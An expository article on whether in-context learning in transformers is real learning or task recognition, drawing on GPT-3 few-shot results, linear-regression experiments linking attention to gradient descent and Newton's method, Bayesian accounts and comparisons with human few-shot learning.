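# In-Context Learning in Transformers and Rapid Adaptation in Humans: Learning or Pattern Completion?

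## What in-context learning is and what would count as learning

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from examples, instructions or feedback in its input, while the model itself does not change. For example, given the three lines "cat → tac3", "stone → enots5" and "bridge →", a good current model should continue with "egdirb6". Without the first two lines, almost anything could follow the arrow. The rule (write the word backwards, then add the number of letters) appears nowhere in the prompt, and the model's developers are unlikely to have trained it on that specific rule.

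A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and changes these lists layer by layer. The weights are the settings that determine how the lists change, and they stay fixed after training. The activations are the intermediate results, which depend on the text. Each layer contains an attention step, which compares a position in the text with earlier positions and copies information from the relevant ones. This is how the lines about "cat" and "stone" can affect what the network computes at "bridge →". The examples change the activations but not the weights, so a new conversation without those lines starts from the same network.

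During training, developers have the network predict the next token in a very large body of text and set its weights by gradient descent, repeatedly shifting them a small step in the direction that most reduces the error. What the network stores this way is called in-weights learning. A model's context is everything it can read when it produces its next output. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) describe in-context learning as shifting the burden from slow weight updates to a fast computation inside a fixed network.

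### The GPT-3 demonstration

The name "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. At the time, developers who wanted a language model to do a particular task usually fine-tuned it, meaning they trained its weights further on thousands of labelled examples or more. Brown and colleagues instead put examples in the prompt, without updating the weights. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, since GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once.

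On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with more examples. If this is learning, it is an unusual kind, because a worked question about one subject does not usually contain the answer to a question about another. The examples can show the type of test and the form an answer should take, so the seven-point gain probably reflects better use of facts that GPT-3 had already stored.

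Other tests look more like the "bridge" prompt. In one, the model had to remove random symbols from a word. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and more steeply in larger models. In another, Brown and colleagues defined a made-up word and asked for a sentence containing it. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote of people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes", which is awkward but inflects the verb plausibly. Brown and colleagues published only five such sentences from the model, but they report that they generated them in one sitting and discarded none.

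They also searched the training text for copies of their test items. Among the reversed words and anagrams, the matches were mostly palindromes and other trivial cases, such as "kayak = kayak", so copied answers are an unlikely explanation. The search does not rule out similar tasks in the training text, and a large sample of the web surely contains word puzzles and dictionary entries with example sentences.

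Brown and colleagues wrote that their terms were meant to stay neutral on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from training. They described a spectrum, from test examples that come from the same distribution as examples in the training data to skills acquired entirely anew. They thought tasks with nonsense words lay towards the new end, while translation had to come from training, and they expected the answer to vary from task to task. In-context learning is no longer confined to text. Google DeepMind's *Video models are in-context learners* reports that two off-the-shelf video generators, Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, make fewer errors on many vision and reasoning tasks when the prompt contains more examples, again without weight updates.

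### Three readings and what they predict

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines a measurable ability at each end of that spectrum. Task recognition means using the context to identify a task already learned in training, then applying the model's prior for that task, which is the set of expectations formed before it sees any examples in the context. Task learning means using the context to work out an input-output rule that the model did not already have from training.

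People who call in-context learning "pattern completion" generally mean task recognition. The phrase has an older use in memory research, where it means recalling a whole from a part, as when a few notes bring back a song. In a transformer, the examples in the prompt are the part and the stored task is the whole.

A third reading holds that both abilities exist and that the training data and the task decide which one does the work. The three readings predict different things in three situations:

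| Reading | Examples contradict prior knowledge | The task is new | The prompt gains more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task recognition | The model keeps to the familiar answer, or switches to another task it knows | It fails, or performs the nearest familiar task | Accuracy levels off once the model has identified the task |
| Task learning by a general procedure | The model follows the examples | It succeeds if the examples pin down the rule | Accuracy keeps rising while the examples still carry information about the rule |
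| Mixture | The outcome depends on the strength of the prior and on the model | Success depends on how varied the training was | An early gain from recognition, then further gains only where task learning is available |

The mixture reading is the easiest to defend and to abuse because it can fit nearly any result after the fact. It becomes a testable hypothesis only when its proponents specify in advance which conditions will produce which behaviour.

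Gibson and colleagues did this in miniature. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of symbols from a fixed collection of sources. Each source was a Markov chain, a random process in which the chance of the next symbol depends only on the current one. A network can predict such sequences in two ways. It can store every source in its weights, work out which one it is reading, and predict accordingly:

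P(next symbol) = Σ P(source *k* given the sequence) × P(next symbol given the current symbol and source *k*)

where the sum runs over the sources from training. This is task recognition in its strict form. If the true source is missing from the sum, no amount of further reading will put it there. Alternatively, the network can ignore the stored sources and count. In the sequence A B A C A B A, the symbol B has followed A twice and C has followed it once, so counting gives B a probability of two thirds as the next symbol. Counting works for a source the network has never met.

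The network memorised its training sources when there were only a few, and did not generalise to sequences from any other source. When it had trained on enough sources, it counted instead, and did as well as possible on sequences from unseen sources. The same architecture can therefore support either reading. It is much harder to determine how much of a large language model's behaviour fits each reading, and an experiment with ten symbols and two layers cannot settle that.

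In this experiment, identifying a known source takes a shorter sequence than estimating an unknown one by counting. Contrary to a common intuition, very fast adaptation is therefore poor evidence of task learning. If anything, we would expect it from a system that already has a good stock of tasks to choose from.

#### When examples contradict the prior

If a prompt labels cheerful film reviews "negative" and gloomy ones "positive", a model that only recognises the task as sentiment classification will keep labelling in the usual way. Pan and colleagues found that models score well above zero even when the examples lack correct labels, which suggests that recognition accounts for part of ordinary performance. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that examples can also pull a model away from its prior. Its experiments gave up to 32 examples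 to models that read both images and text. Where possible, the examples were balanced across the answers so that a model could not gain just by detecting which answer was more frequent.

Even when a model follows examples that contradict what it learned in training, this doesn't settle whether it is learning from them. It may have already encountered the task "do the usual task with the labels swapped" in training.

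#### When the task is new

Whether a task is new depends on the level at which one describes it. Reversing a word and counting letters are both familiar, but the combination in the "bridge" prompt may not be. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a paper on compositionality (the building of complex wholes from known parts), describes this difficulty using two loops. The outer loop is the training that sets the weights, and the inner loop is whatever procedure the network then runs on its context. Training on many tasks so that the inner loop becomes good at new ones is called meta-learning. A problem can be new to the inner loop, which has to generalise from the examples in the context, even though the outer loop has already trained the network on many problems of that type.

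Whether a model has seen a task before seems to depend on what counts as the same task: the same items, the same rule with other items, or the same family of rules. A test of task learning has to specify which definition it uses.

#### When the prompt gains more examples

Pan and colleagues tested the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families on a wide range of classification datasets. Performance from task recognition did not improve with more examples or larger models. Task learning appeared as models grew, and it improved consistently with more examples. This is some of the clearest evidence that in-context learning combines the two, although these model families are now several generations old.

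In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked the two abilities through training and found that they compete with each other. Stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning overall.

In applied work the curve is usually harder to interpret. *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (2026) describes a system that predicts which students will drop out of an online course. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.84 with no examples. The score fell slightly with one example per category, rose to 0.89 with three and 0.90 with five, then fell again at ten and twenty. The paper attributes the early dip to the model relying on familiar tasks before it adapts to the current one, and suggests that the longer prompt may have caused the later fall. Both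 explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them. If a model is learning the task, its curve should rise, but a flat or falling curve may only mean that the model handles long prompts badly.

### Behaviour, algorithm and retention

Much of the disagreement over whether in-context learning is "really" learning comes from running three questions together.

One question is whether the behaviour meets a definition of learning. If learning means doing better at a task as a result of experience with it, the behaviour on the "bridge" prompt easily qualifies. It may not qualify under a stricter definition, such as the formal one that the researcher Adrian de Wynter uses.

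Another question is which algorithm produces the behaviour. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argue that the network in effect performs gradient descent as it reads, while other work points to induction heads, attention mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what was paired with it. The training method does not settle this because, as *From Frege to chatGPT* notes, the inner loop (adaptation in context) may update differently from the outer loop (training) and have different biases. Identifying the algorithm would not settle what counts as learning either, because a network could meet a behavioural standard by an inelegant method, or run a textbook learning procedure and still get the answer wrong.

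Another possible criterion for learning is retention. Once the examples leave the context, the weights keep no trace of them, so the model can use the rule again only if someone supplies the text again. Some people think this alone disqualifies the process as learning, although on most accounts a person who works out the rule of a card game, plays one hand and forgets the rule by morning did learn it for that evening.

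### The comparison with people

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between working memory, which holds a small amount of information while a person is using it, and slower learning, which leaves lasting changes in the brain. A transformer's activations can be loosely compared to working memory, and its weights to slow learning. However, even GPT-3 could keep about two thousand tokens available at once, far more than a person can hold in mind. People also tend to learn something lasting from what they hold in working memory, without trying, while a transformer with fixed weights does not.

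In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published the classic demonstration of human few-shot generalisation, meaning correct responses to new cases after a handful of examples. Their Omniglot dataset, as *From Continuous Observations to Symbolic Concepts* describes it, contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each character written by 20 people. In the main task, a participant sees one new character and must find the same character among others from its alphabet. Other tasks involve breaking a character into parts, producing new examples of it and inventing new characters of a given type. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* reviews the classification test, calls people's performance remarkable, and notes that even young children can learn a visual category from one or a few examples.

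An adult who meets an unfamiliar letter has years of reading and writing behind them, so such results can't easily serve as a standard of real learning against which a transformer's performance is mere recognition. According to *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity*, the computer model that Lake and his colleagues built to account for one-shot learning also starts with prior knowledge, a library of simple strokes from which it composes characters. *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* makes the same point about rules. Someone who sees "alice" turned into capitals and reversed can guess the rule from that one example because they already have the concepts "uppercase" and "reverse". As a rough guide to the number of such concepts, the paper cites an estimate that the average adult knows between 10,000 and 42,000 words.

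Human success with few examples may also be partly recognition, and its speed is a reason to suspect so. Brown and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that it is unclear what humans learn from scratch and what they owe to earlier demonstrations. The priors also differ in kind. GPT-3 was trained on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime, while a person's priors come from having a body, a childhood and whatever evolution supplied. Researchers can search a model's training data for a task if the developer makes the data available, but they can't search a person's past experience. Experimenters therefore have to teach both learners the same new material or look for tasks that neither is likely to have met.

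## Does fitting a line from examples in the prompt work by gradient descent?

Line fitting is one of the few tasks for which researchers can control all of a transformer's training data and also know the best possible answer, so it is well suited to studying which algorithm a network runs on its context. A network with a single, simplified attention layer learns to take one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks reach the answer faster than ordinary gradient descent could, and there is only weak evidence that language models trained on text do anything similar.

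### The test bed

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer from scratch only on sequences of numbers. Each sequence came from a new linear function f(x) = w·x, where x is a list of 20 numbers, w is a list of 20 coefficients, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The network read x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, and had to predict each output from the pairs before it. It had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and its training covered 32 million random functions. Garg and colleagues then kept the weights fixed and tested the network on new functions.

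They compared the transformer with least squares, which picks the coefficients that give the smallest total squared error on the examples. Without noise, 20 examples are enough to determine 20 coefficients, so least squares makes no error from that point on. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It also tracked least squares closely with fewer than 20 examples.

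Task recognition in the strict sense can't explain this. If the network had stored all 32 million training functions and used the best match, its error would have been about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 functions did about as well as the original, although using the best stored match would have given an error of about 0.5. The network must be computing the coefficients, or something equivalent, from the examples. This is task learning for the individual function but not for the family, because the network had already learned in training that every function would be linear.

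Garg and colleagues also kept the examples fixed and varied only the query, the new input whose output the network has to predict. For typical inputs, the predictions lay close to a straight line, and its slope matched the true coefficients almost perfectly once the prompt contained 20 examples. The network therefore behaved as though it used the same coefficients for every query.

The method also works for other families of functions. One network learned to fit decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. After 100 examples from an unseen tree, its error was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program. The transformer had an advantage because every tree in its training had four levels and tested only whether some number in the input was positive, while XGBoost had to infer this from the examples. When Garg and colleagues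 gave XGBoost only the signs of the inputs, its error fell to 0.31. Some of the remaining gap probably also comes from the transformer's prior about which trees are likely.

Another network, trained to imitate small neural networks, could also fit linear functions, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. This is modest transfer, since two units in one of those small networks can together produce a linear function.

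### One attention layer as one gradient step

Different algorithms can make the same predictions, so showing that a transformer's predictions match those of least squares does not reveal which algorithm it uses. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that it uses gradient descent and showed how a single attention layer could carry this out.

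Suppose we fit ŷ = w·x to n examples by gradient descent, starting from w = 0. The loss is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its gradient is (1/n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At w = 0 the gradient is −(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. One step against it, with learning rate η, gives w = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the query is then

prediction = (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_query)

This has the form of an attention calculation. Each token holds an example's input and output, and the last token holds the query with a zero in place of the answer. The layer takes the dot product of the query with each xᵢ, multiplies the corresponding yᵢ by the result, and adds up these products. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote out the four matrices that do this. Two select the x part of a token, one selects the y part, and one multiplies by η/n. Their version has a minus sign, which the output layer reverses.

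The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit the rule y = 2x. With η = 0.2 and a query of 3, the dot products of the inputs with the query are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Weighting the outputs by these dot products gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and multiplying by η/n = 0.1 gives 3.0. Gradient descent gives the same prediction. The gradient at w = 0 is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2)/2 = −5, so one step moves w from 0 to 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the prediction is 1 × 3 = 3.0.

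The right answer is 6, so one step covers half the distance. To allow a second step, each layer in the construction updates the examples as well as the query. The first layer subtracts the new w's prediction from each yᵢ, which leaves (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second layer with the same weights then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. Two ordinary gradient steps also give 4.5, with w = 1.5. Exact least squares gives w = Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ² = 10/5 = 2, and so a prediction of 6. The network represents w only implicitly, in its activations.

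Unlike this one, a standard attention layer passes the dot products through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to one. For dot products of 3 and 6, the shares are about 5% and 95%, so the layer would return a weighted average of 2 and 4, about 3.9. No weighted average of 2 and 4 can reach 6, so the exact equivalence needs a "linear" attention layer, which has no softmax.

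A hand-built layer shows only what a transformer could do, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on random tasks, each with ten examples of ten-number inputs. They compared it with one gradient step whose learning rate they had tuned, and the predictions agreed almost perfectly over 10,000 test tasks. After a simple rescaling, the trained matrices visibly matched the hand-built ones, and a layer that averaged the two sets of weights performed just as well. This is unusually good evidence about the mechanism because it includes the weights as well as the outputs.

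The construction assumes that each token contains both an input and its output, but most prompts put them in separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on such prompts, the first layer appeared to learn to copy each output into the token with the matching input. The second layer then took one gradient step. The copying layer needed softmax, and training took about ten times as long.

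Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that a single linear layer reaches its lowest possible average error on random regression tasks when its weights carry out one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent, which is why training should lead to such weights. Preconditioning adjusts the step separately for each direction of the input, according to how much the inputs vary along it.

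For inputs that are single numbers with mean zero and variance v, their formula reduces to a learning rate of n/((n + 2)v). With two examples and a variance of 2.5, this gives 0.2, the rate in the example above. A rate of 0.4 would have reached 6 in one step, but the layer's weights fix the rate before any examples are given. On other pairs of examples from the same distribution, 0.4 would overshoot, sometimes badly, and 0.2 does better on average.

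### What deeper networks compute

Von Oswald and colleagues found that linear networks with several layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient descent steps. Gradient descent could match the networks once the researchers added a correction at each layer, which shrinks the inputs along the directions where they vary most so that the next step treats all directions more evenly. For a five-layer network, this required tuning a learning rate and a correction strength for each layer. The match was then nearly perfect, but having ten adjustable numbers made a close match easier to get. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

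Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared standard transformers with softmax attention to several textbook methods. One-layer transformers most closely matched a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Transformers with two to four layers most closely matched ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, and those with eight or more layers most closely matched ordinary least squares.

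The method whose predictions are closest to the model's is not necessarily the one the model uses. For inputs that are single numbers, ridge regression with penalty λ gives w = Σxᵢyᵢ/(Σxᵢ² + λ). In our example, a penalty of 5 gives w = 10/(5 + 5) = 1 and a prediction of 3.0, the same as one gradient step, so that prediction alone can't distinguish the two methods. Akyürek and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by using eight-number inputs, many random tasks, and prompts with too few examples to determine the coefficients, where different methods give different predictions. Their comparison can still rank only the methods they included.

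When the outputs in the examples were noisy, the network's predictions matched ridge regression with a penalty equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients. This is the correct Bayesian penalty for a learner who knows both variances, and the network could only have learned them in training. It estimates the particular function from the examples, weighting them according to this prior knowledge.

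Akyürek and colleagues also used probes, small auxiliary networks trained to recover a chosen quantity from the network's activations. In a problem with four-number inputs, probes could first recover the sum Σyᵢxᵢ around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients around layer 12, the same order as in a textbook calculation. This supports the algorithmic account but does not prove it, because a probe can recover a quantity that the network never uses.

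The best evidence against plain gradient descent in deeper networks is their speed. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared a 12-layer transformer with Iterative Newton's Method. Least squares requires dividing by Σxᵢ² or, for longer inputs, inverting the matrix S that takes its place. Newton's method approximates the inverse M by repeating

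M_new = 2M − M·S·M

and predicts with w = M·Σyᵢxᵢ. In our example S is 5 and the true inverse is 0.2. If we start both methods at the same prediction, with M = 0.1 for Newton's method, they proceed as follows:

| Approximation | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| Fourth | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| Fifth | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

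Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step. Newton's method squares the error, measured as a fraction of the answer, so an error of a half becomes a quarter and then a sixteenth.

Fu and colleagues trained a separate output layer for each depth of the transformer so they could read a prediction after every layer. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match each layer's prediction grew exponentially with depth. They then made the problem harder by giving half the input directions 100 times the variance of the others. Gradient descent now needed 2,000 steps to converge, far more than a 12-layer transformer could take at one step per layer, but the transformer still did about as well as 21 Newton iterations.

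Another method that uses the curvature of the loss fits about as well as Newton's method, so Fu and colleagues do not claim that the network runs Newton's method in particular. They proved that a transformer can compute one Newton iteration per layer, with eight further layers for setup and readout. The trained network seems to compute three iterations per layer with only 12 layers in all, so it presumably does something other than what the proof describes.

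Part of this dispute is about what counts as gradient descent. Ahn and colleagues point out that preconditioned gradient descent becomes Newton's method if the preconditioner is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the example inputs. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) reports that in a two-layer model with shared weights and two-dimensional inputs, the best preconditioner also rotates the step once the prompt holds 15 or more examples. If "gradient descent" covers every such correction, the hypothesis survives but rules out very little.

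A small network may not need gradient descent steps to fit the line. Least squares involves a division, which attention does not easily perform. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gets the division from layer normalisation, a standard part of a transformer that divides activations by their spread. Some trained networks mainly used this method, although another mechanism improved the fit. The experiment used the least-squares answer as the training target, which may have made this result more likely. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a second construction that computes the exact answer directly, using linear attention in which each position can read only earlier ones.

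### Inputs unlike the training inputs

If a network had learned least squares, it would get the right answer from any noise-free examples that determine the coefficients, wherever the examples came from.

Garg and colleagues found that their network stayed accurate under some changes to the inputs. When all the examples came from one region of the input space and the query from another, the error after 40 examples was still small, at 0.004 compared with the usual 0.0006. Rescaling the inputs caused much larger errors, 0.58 when they were multiplied by three and 0.30 when they were divided by three, whereas least squares would still have made no error.

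In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager report that, across a series of such tests, their transformers failed to generalise when the prompts came from a different distribution than the training data. Inputs from the training distribution tended to share two dominant directions in the activations, while unfamiliar inputs tended not to. Error tended to be lower when this pattern was clearer. This suggests that the network's procedure is tied to the kind of data it was trained on, though the correlation cannot show that losing the pattern causes the failure.

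Failure on larger inputs is evidence against least squares, but not against gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. If we double the inputs in our example, the same rule gives (2, 4) and (4, 8). With η still at 0.2, the first step moves w to 4, twice the correct value, the second moves it back to 0, and w keeps alternating between the two. Von Oswald and colleagues saw a similar failure in their single-layer experiment, where the trained layer and the tuned gradient step deteriorated together outside the training range.

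Changing the outputs is a sharper test. In both least squares and gradient descent starting from zero weights, doubling every yᵢ doubles the prediction, whatever the learning rate. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) tested a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 20 examples and five unknowns. The transformer was more brittle than gradient descent when the outputs came from a new distribution and the inputs were distributed as in training.

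The figures from Garg and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they tripled the coefficients, which triples every output, the squared error should have risen at most ninefold under either method. It rose about 46-fold, from 0.0006 to 0.0278.

Deep trained networks therefore run neither textbook algorithm exactly. They seem to use an approximation that works well within the range covered by training. I would still count this as learning within that range, because the network infers coefficients that were not in its training data. But its success there does not reliably predict how it will handle other kinds of data.

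### Language models trained on text

The networks discussed so far were all trained on prompts made of input-output pairs from the same family as the test. Language models are trained on ordinary text, and nobody sets their weights to fit lines. They can still do some line fitting. Garg and colleagues cite earlier tests in which GPT-3 reached non-trivial accuracy on small tables of data and on problems with one or two input variables. As with small networks, accuracy alone does not show which algorithm they use.

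Dai and colleagues made the bolder claim that in-context learning in language models is a kind of implicit fine-tuning. They started from a formal similarity between an attention layer and a linear layer updated by gradient descent. They also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in real models on language tasks and concluded that a model with examples in its prompt behaves much like one fine-tuned on them.

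Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, put the claim to a direct test. They gave LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, between one and eight examples of a classification task, such as sorting news stories by topic. In one condition the examples stood in the prompt. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the same examples and then left them out of the prompt. They compared the outputs in three ways:

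- accuracy, counting an answer as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary;
- the overlap between the ten most probable tokens in each condition;
- a similarity score that also takes account of the probabilities of the shared tokens.

All three showed a clear gap. The most probable tokens agreed less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 0.36 to 0.49 on the four tasks. Fine-tuning on 512 examples raised them to 0.65 to 0.75, roughly the same as prompting with far fewer examples. Shen and colleagues suggest task recognition as a possible explanation.

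A separate argument comes from the order of the examples. Batch gradient descent averages over all the examples before it takes a step, so their order cannot matter. Shen and colleagues put the same eight examples into ten different orders and measured how much the model's output probabilities varied. With the examples in the prompt, the probabilities varied considerably, and more than they did under two variants of gradient descent. In-context learning in this model therefore cannot be exactly equivalent to batch gradient descent. The model could still be doing something similar, for example a form of gradient descent that gives more influence to examples in certain positions.

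Shen and colleagues also base an argument on LLaMA's weights. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues would require more than 99.99% of the entries in two of LLaMA's matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are much denser. This argument is less convincing because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices have to match. A network that stores its inputs as mixtures of many activations could also do the same calculation with hardly any zeros in its matrices.

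Shen and colleagues acknowledge a further gap in their experiments. According to the theory, the examples update a small implicit model somewhere inside the transformer, but nobody knows where. They tried fine-tuning one matrix in a middle layer and one in a deep layer, and neither reproduced the effect of the prompt, but they could not feasibly search every possible part of the network. They also concede that the hypothesis they tested, equivalence for any pretrained model and any well-defined task, may be stronger than necessary.

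### Context as a change of weights

A more general result avoids these objections because it assumes almost nothing about what the network has learned. In a transformer, an attention layer usually feeds into a small network called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Let W be the first weight matrix of the MLP. Let a be what it receives at the query when the prompt contains no examples, and a_C what it receives when the examples are there. Then

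W·a_C = (W + ΔW)·a, where ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a_C − a), the difference that the examples made, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². The MLP therefore produces the same result with altered weights and no examples as it does with its original weights and the examples. The change has rank one, meaning that the whole matrix is a single column times a single row, so it is about as simple as a change to a matrix can be. If a bypass connection carries the attention output around the MLP, a bias term must also change.

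It is reasonable to take this identity seriously as part of an explanation. It is exact, and it applies to softmax attention and to models trained on ordinary text, where the gradient-descent construction has trouble. It shows how a network with fixed weights can act as though it had different ones, which makes learning without weight updates less mysterious. If the examples are added one at a time, each change in ΔW also takes the form of a gradient step on a loss that depends on the latest token, so reading a prompt looks somewhat like training on it.

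However, the identity holds whatever the layer computes, as long as a is not zero. It holds for an untrained network with random weights, for a prompt full of random words, and for examples that make the answer worse. The resemblance to gradient descent is just as general, because any change to a matrix is a gradient step on some linear loss. Since both hold whether or not a network learns from its context, neither can be evidence that a particular network does.

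The weight change also depends on the query. Suppose that W leaves its input as it is, and that for one query the examples turn a = (1, 0) into a_C = (1, 2). The formula gives a ΔW that adds twice the first entry to the second. Now suppose that for another query the examples turn (0, 1) into (3, 1). The first ΔW leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so the second query needs a different one. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces one set of weights that is used for every later query.

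By contrast, the weight change from the gradient step in the linear layer, (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, depends on the examples but not the query, so the same w = 1 gives 3 for a query of 3 and 30 for a query of 30. Garg and colleagues found that their network's predictions also fitted a single set of coefficients as the query varied. To learn something about a language model from the rank-one result, one could compute ΔW for one question, remove the examples, and test whether applying the same ΔW improves the answers to other questions of the same kind.

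## How many tasks a model must train on before it can learn a new one

Most of the line-fitting networks described so far trained on a practically unlimited number of functions, so memorising any of them would have helped little. A network trained on only a few tasks does memorise them, and it then treats every new prompt as if it came from one of those tasks. The same kind of network can solve new tasks if its training is varied enough. In the best-known experiment on this, the change came between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks, but the number depends heavily on the network and the problem.

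### In-context learning as inference over known tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) formalized the task-recognition interpretation mathematically. A document usually keeps to one subject and one format, so a model must infer what kind of document it is to predict the next words well. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. In short biographies, for example, a nationality and then an occupation usually follow the name. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", each line fits that pattern, and the model can continue with "Polish".

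The prediction is an average over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt, as with the stored sources in the experiment by Gibson and colleagues. The examples affect the prediction mainly by changing these weights. By Bayes' rule, each weight is proportional to the concept's prior probability from training multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that concept. As examples accumulate, one concept comes to have most of the weight.

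The difficulty is that a prompt joins examples in ways that ordinary text rarely does. In a real biography, "German" is hardly ever followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, with unlimited examples, the model still makes the best possible predictions if the evidence within each example outweighs the error from these unnatural joins. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that training included the concept behind the prompt.

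They also trained networks on an artificial language with five concepts, each a random process that generates symbols. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In some versions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none and recovered only when more were added, possibly because the prompt format was unfamiliar. When the prompts came from five new concepts, in-context learning failed. The recognition reading predicts this failure, but the networks had trained on only five concepts, so the result is weak evidence about networks with more varied training.

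A guarantee for unlimited examples doesn't explain why a handful is often enough. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved a result for finite numbers of examples, allowing for a model that has learned its training distribution imperfectly. Their argument goes roughly as follows. On average, an example is more probable under the true task than under any other. The examples are independent, so these advantages multiply, and the relative probability of each other task shrinks exponentially as examples are added. Once the true task is much more probable than the others, the model gives the same answer as someone who knew the task from the start, except where two answers are almost equally likely and the choice hardly affects the error rate.

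The proof still holds if someone randomly flips the labels in the prompt, because the model can identify the task from the inputs alone. Wies and colleagues therefore conclude that, under their assumptions, the model uses the examples mainly to recognize a task it already knows and learns little new from them.

I think this conclusion comes more from the theorem's assumptions than from its proof. The theorem assumes that the training mixture included every test task with at least some minimum probability. Under that assumption, recognizing the task is enough to perform well from few examples, but the theorem cannot show that a model is limited to recognition. Wies and colleagues leave tasks outside the training distribution as an open question.

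### A recogniser and a learner on the same examples

Suppose a network has trained on only two functions, y = x and y = 3x, equally often and with a noise variance of 1. The new task has a slope of 2.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, every example is x = 1, y = 2.4.

A recogniser considers only the slopes 1 and 3. After n examples, it gives each slope w a weight of

exp(−n(2.4 − w)²/2)

and averages the two slopes using these weights. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of 3 by about 2.2, because (1.4² − 0.6²)/2 = 0.8 and e^0.8 ≈ 2.2. After five examples the odds are about 55 to 1, and the estimate is 2.96.

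A learner that uses ridge regression allows for every possible slope. Its prior over slopes is a standard normal distribution, and its estimate is Σxy/(Σx² + 1), which is 12/6 = 2.0 after five examples.

| Examples | Recogniser's estimate | Ridge learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.38 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2.66 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 2.38 |

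Only the ridge learner approaches the true slope of 2.4. The recogniser's estimate is almost exactly right after one example, but only because it still gives weight to both 1 and 3, and the average happens to fall near 2.4. Further examples shift more of the weight to the wrong slope. A test that stopped after two examples would therefore wrongly favour the recogniser.

If the true slope were 3 and every example were x = 1, y = 3, the recogniser would estimate 3.00 after five examples and the learner would estimate 2.50, so the recogniser would do better. Memorising is the better strategy on the tasks from training, so it is surprising that a trained network would ever do anything else.

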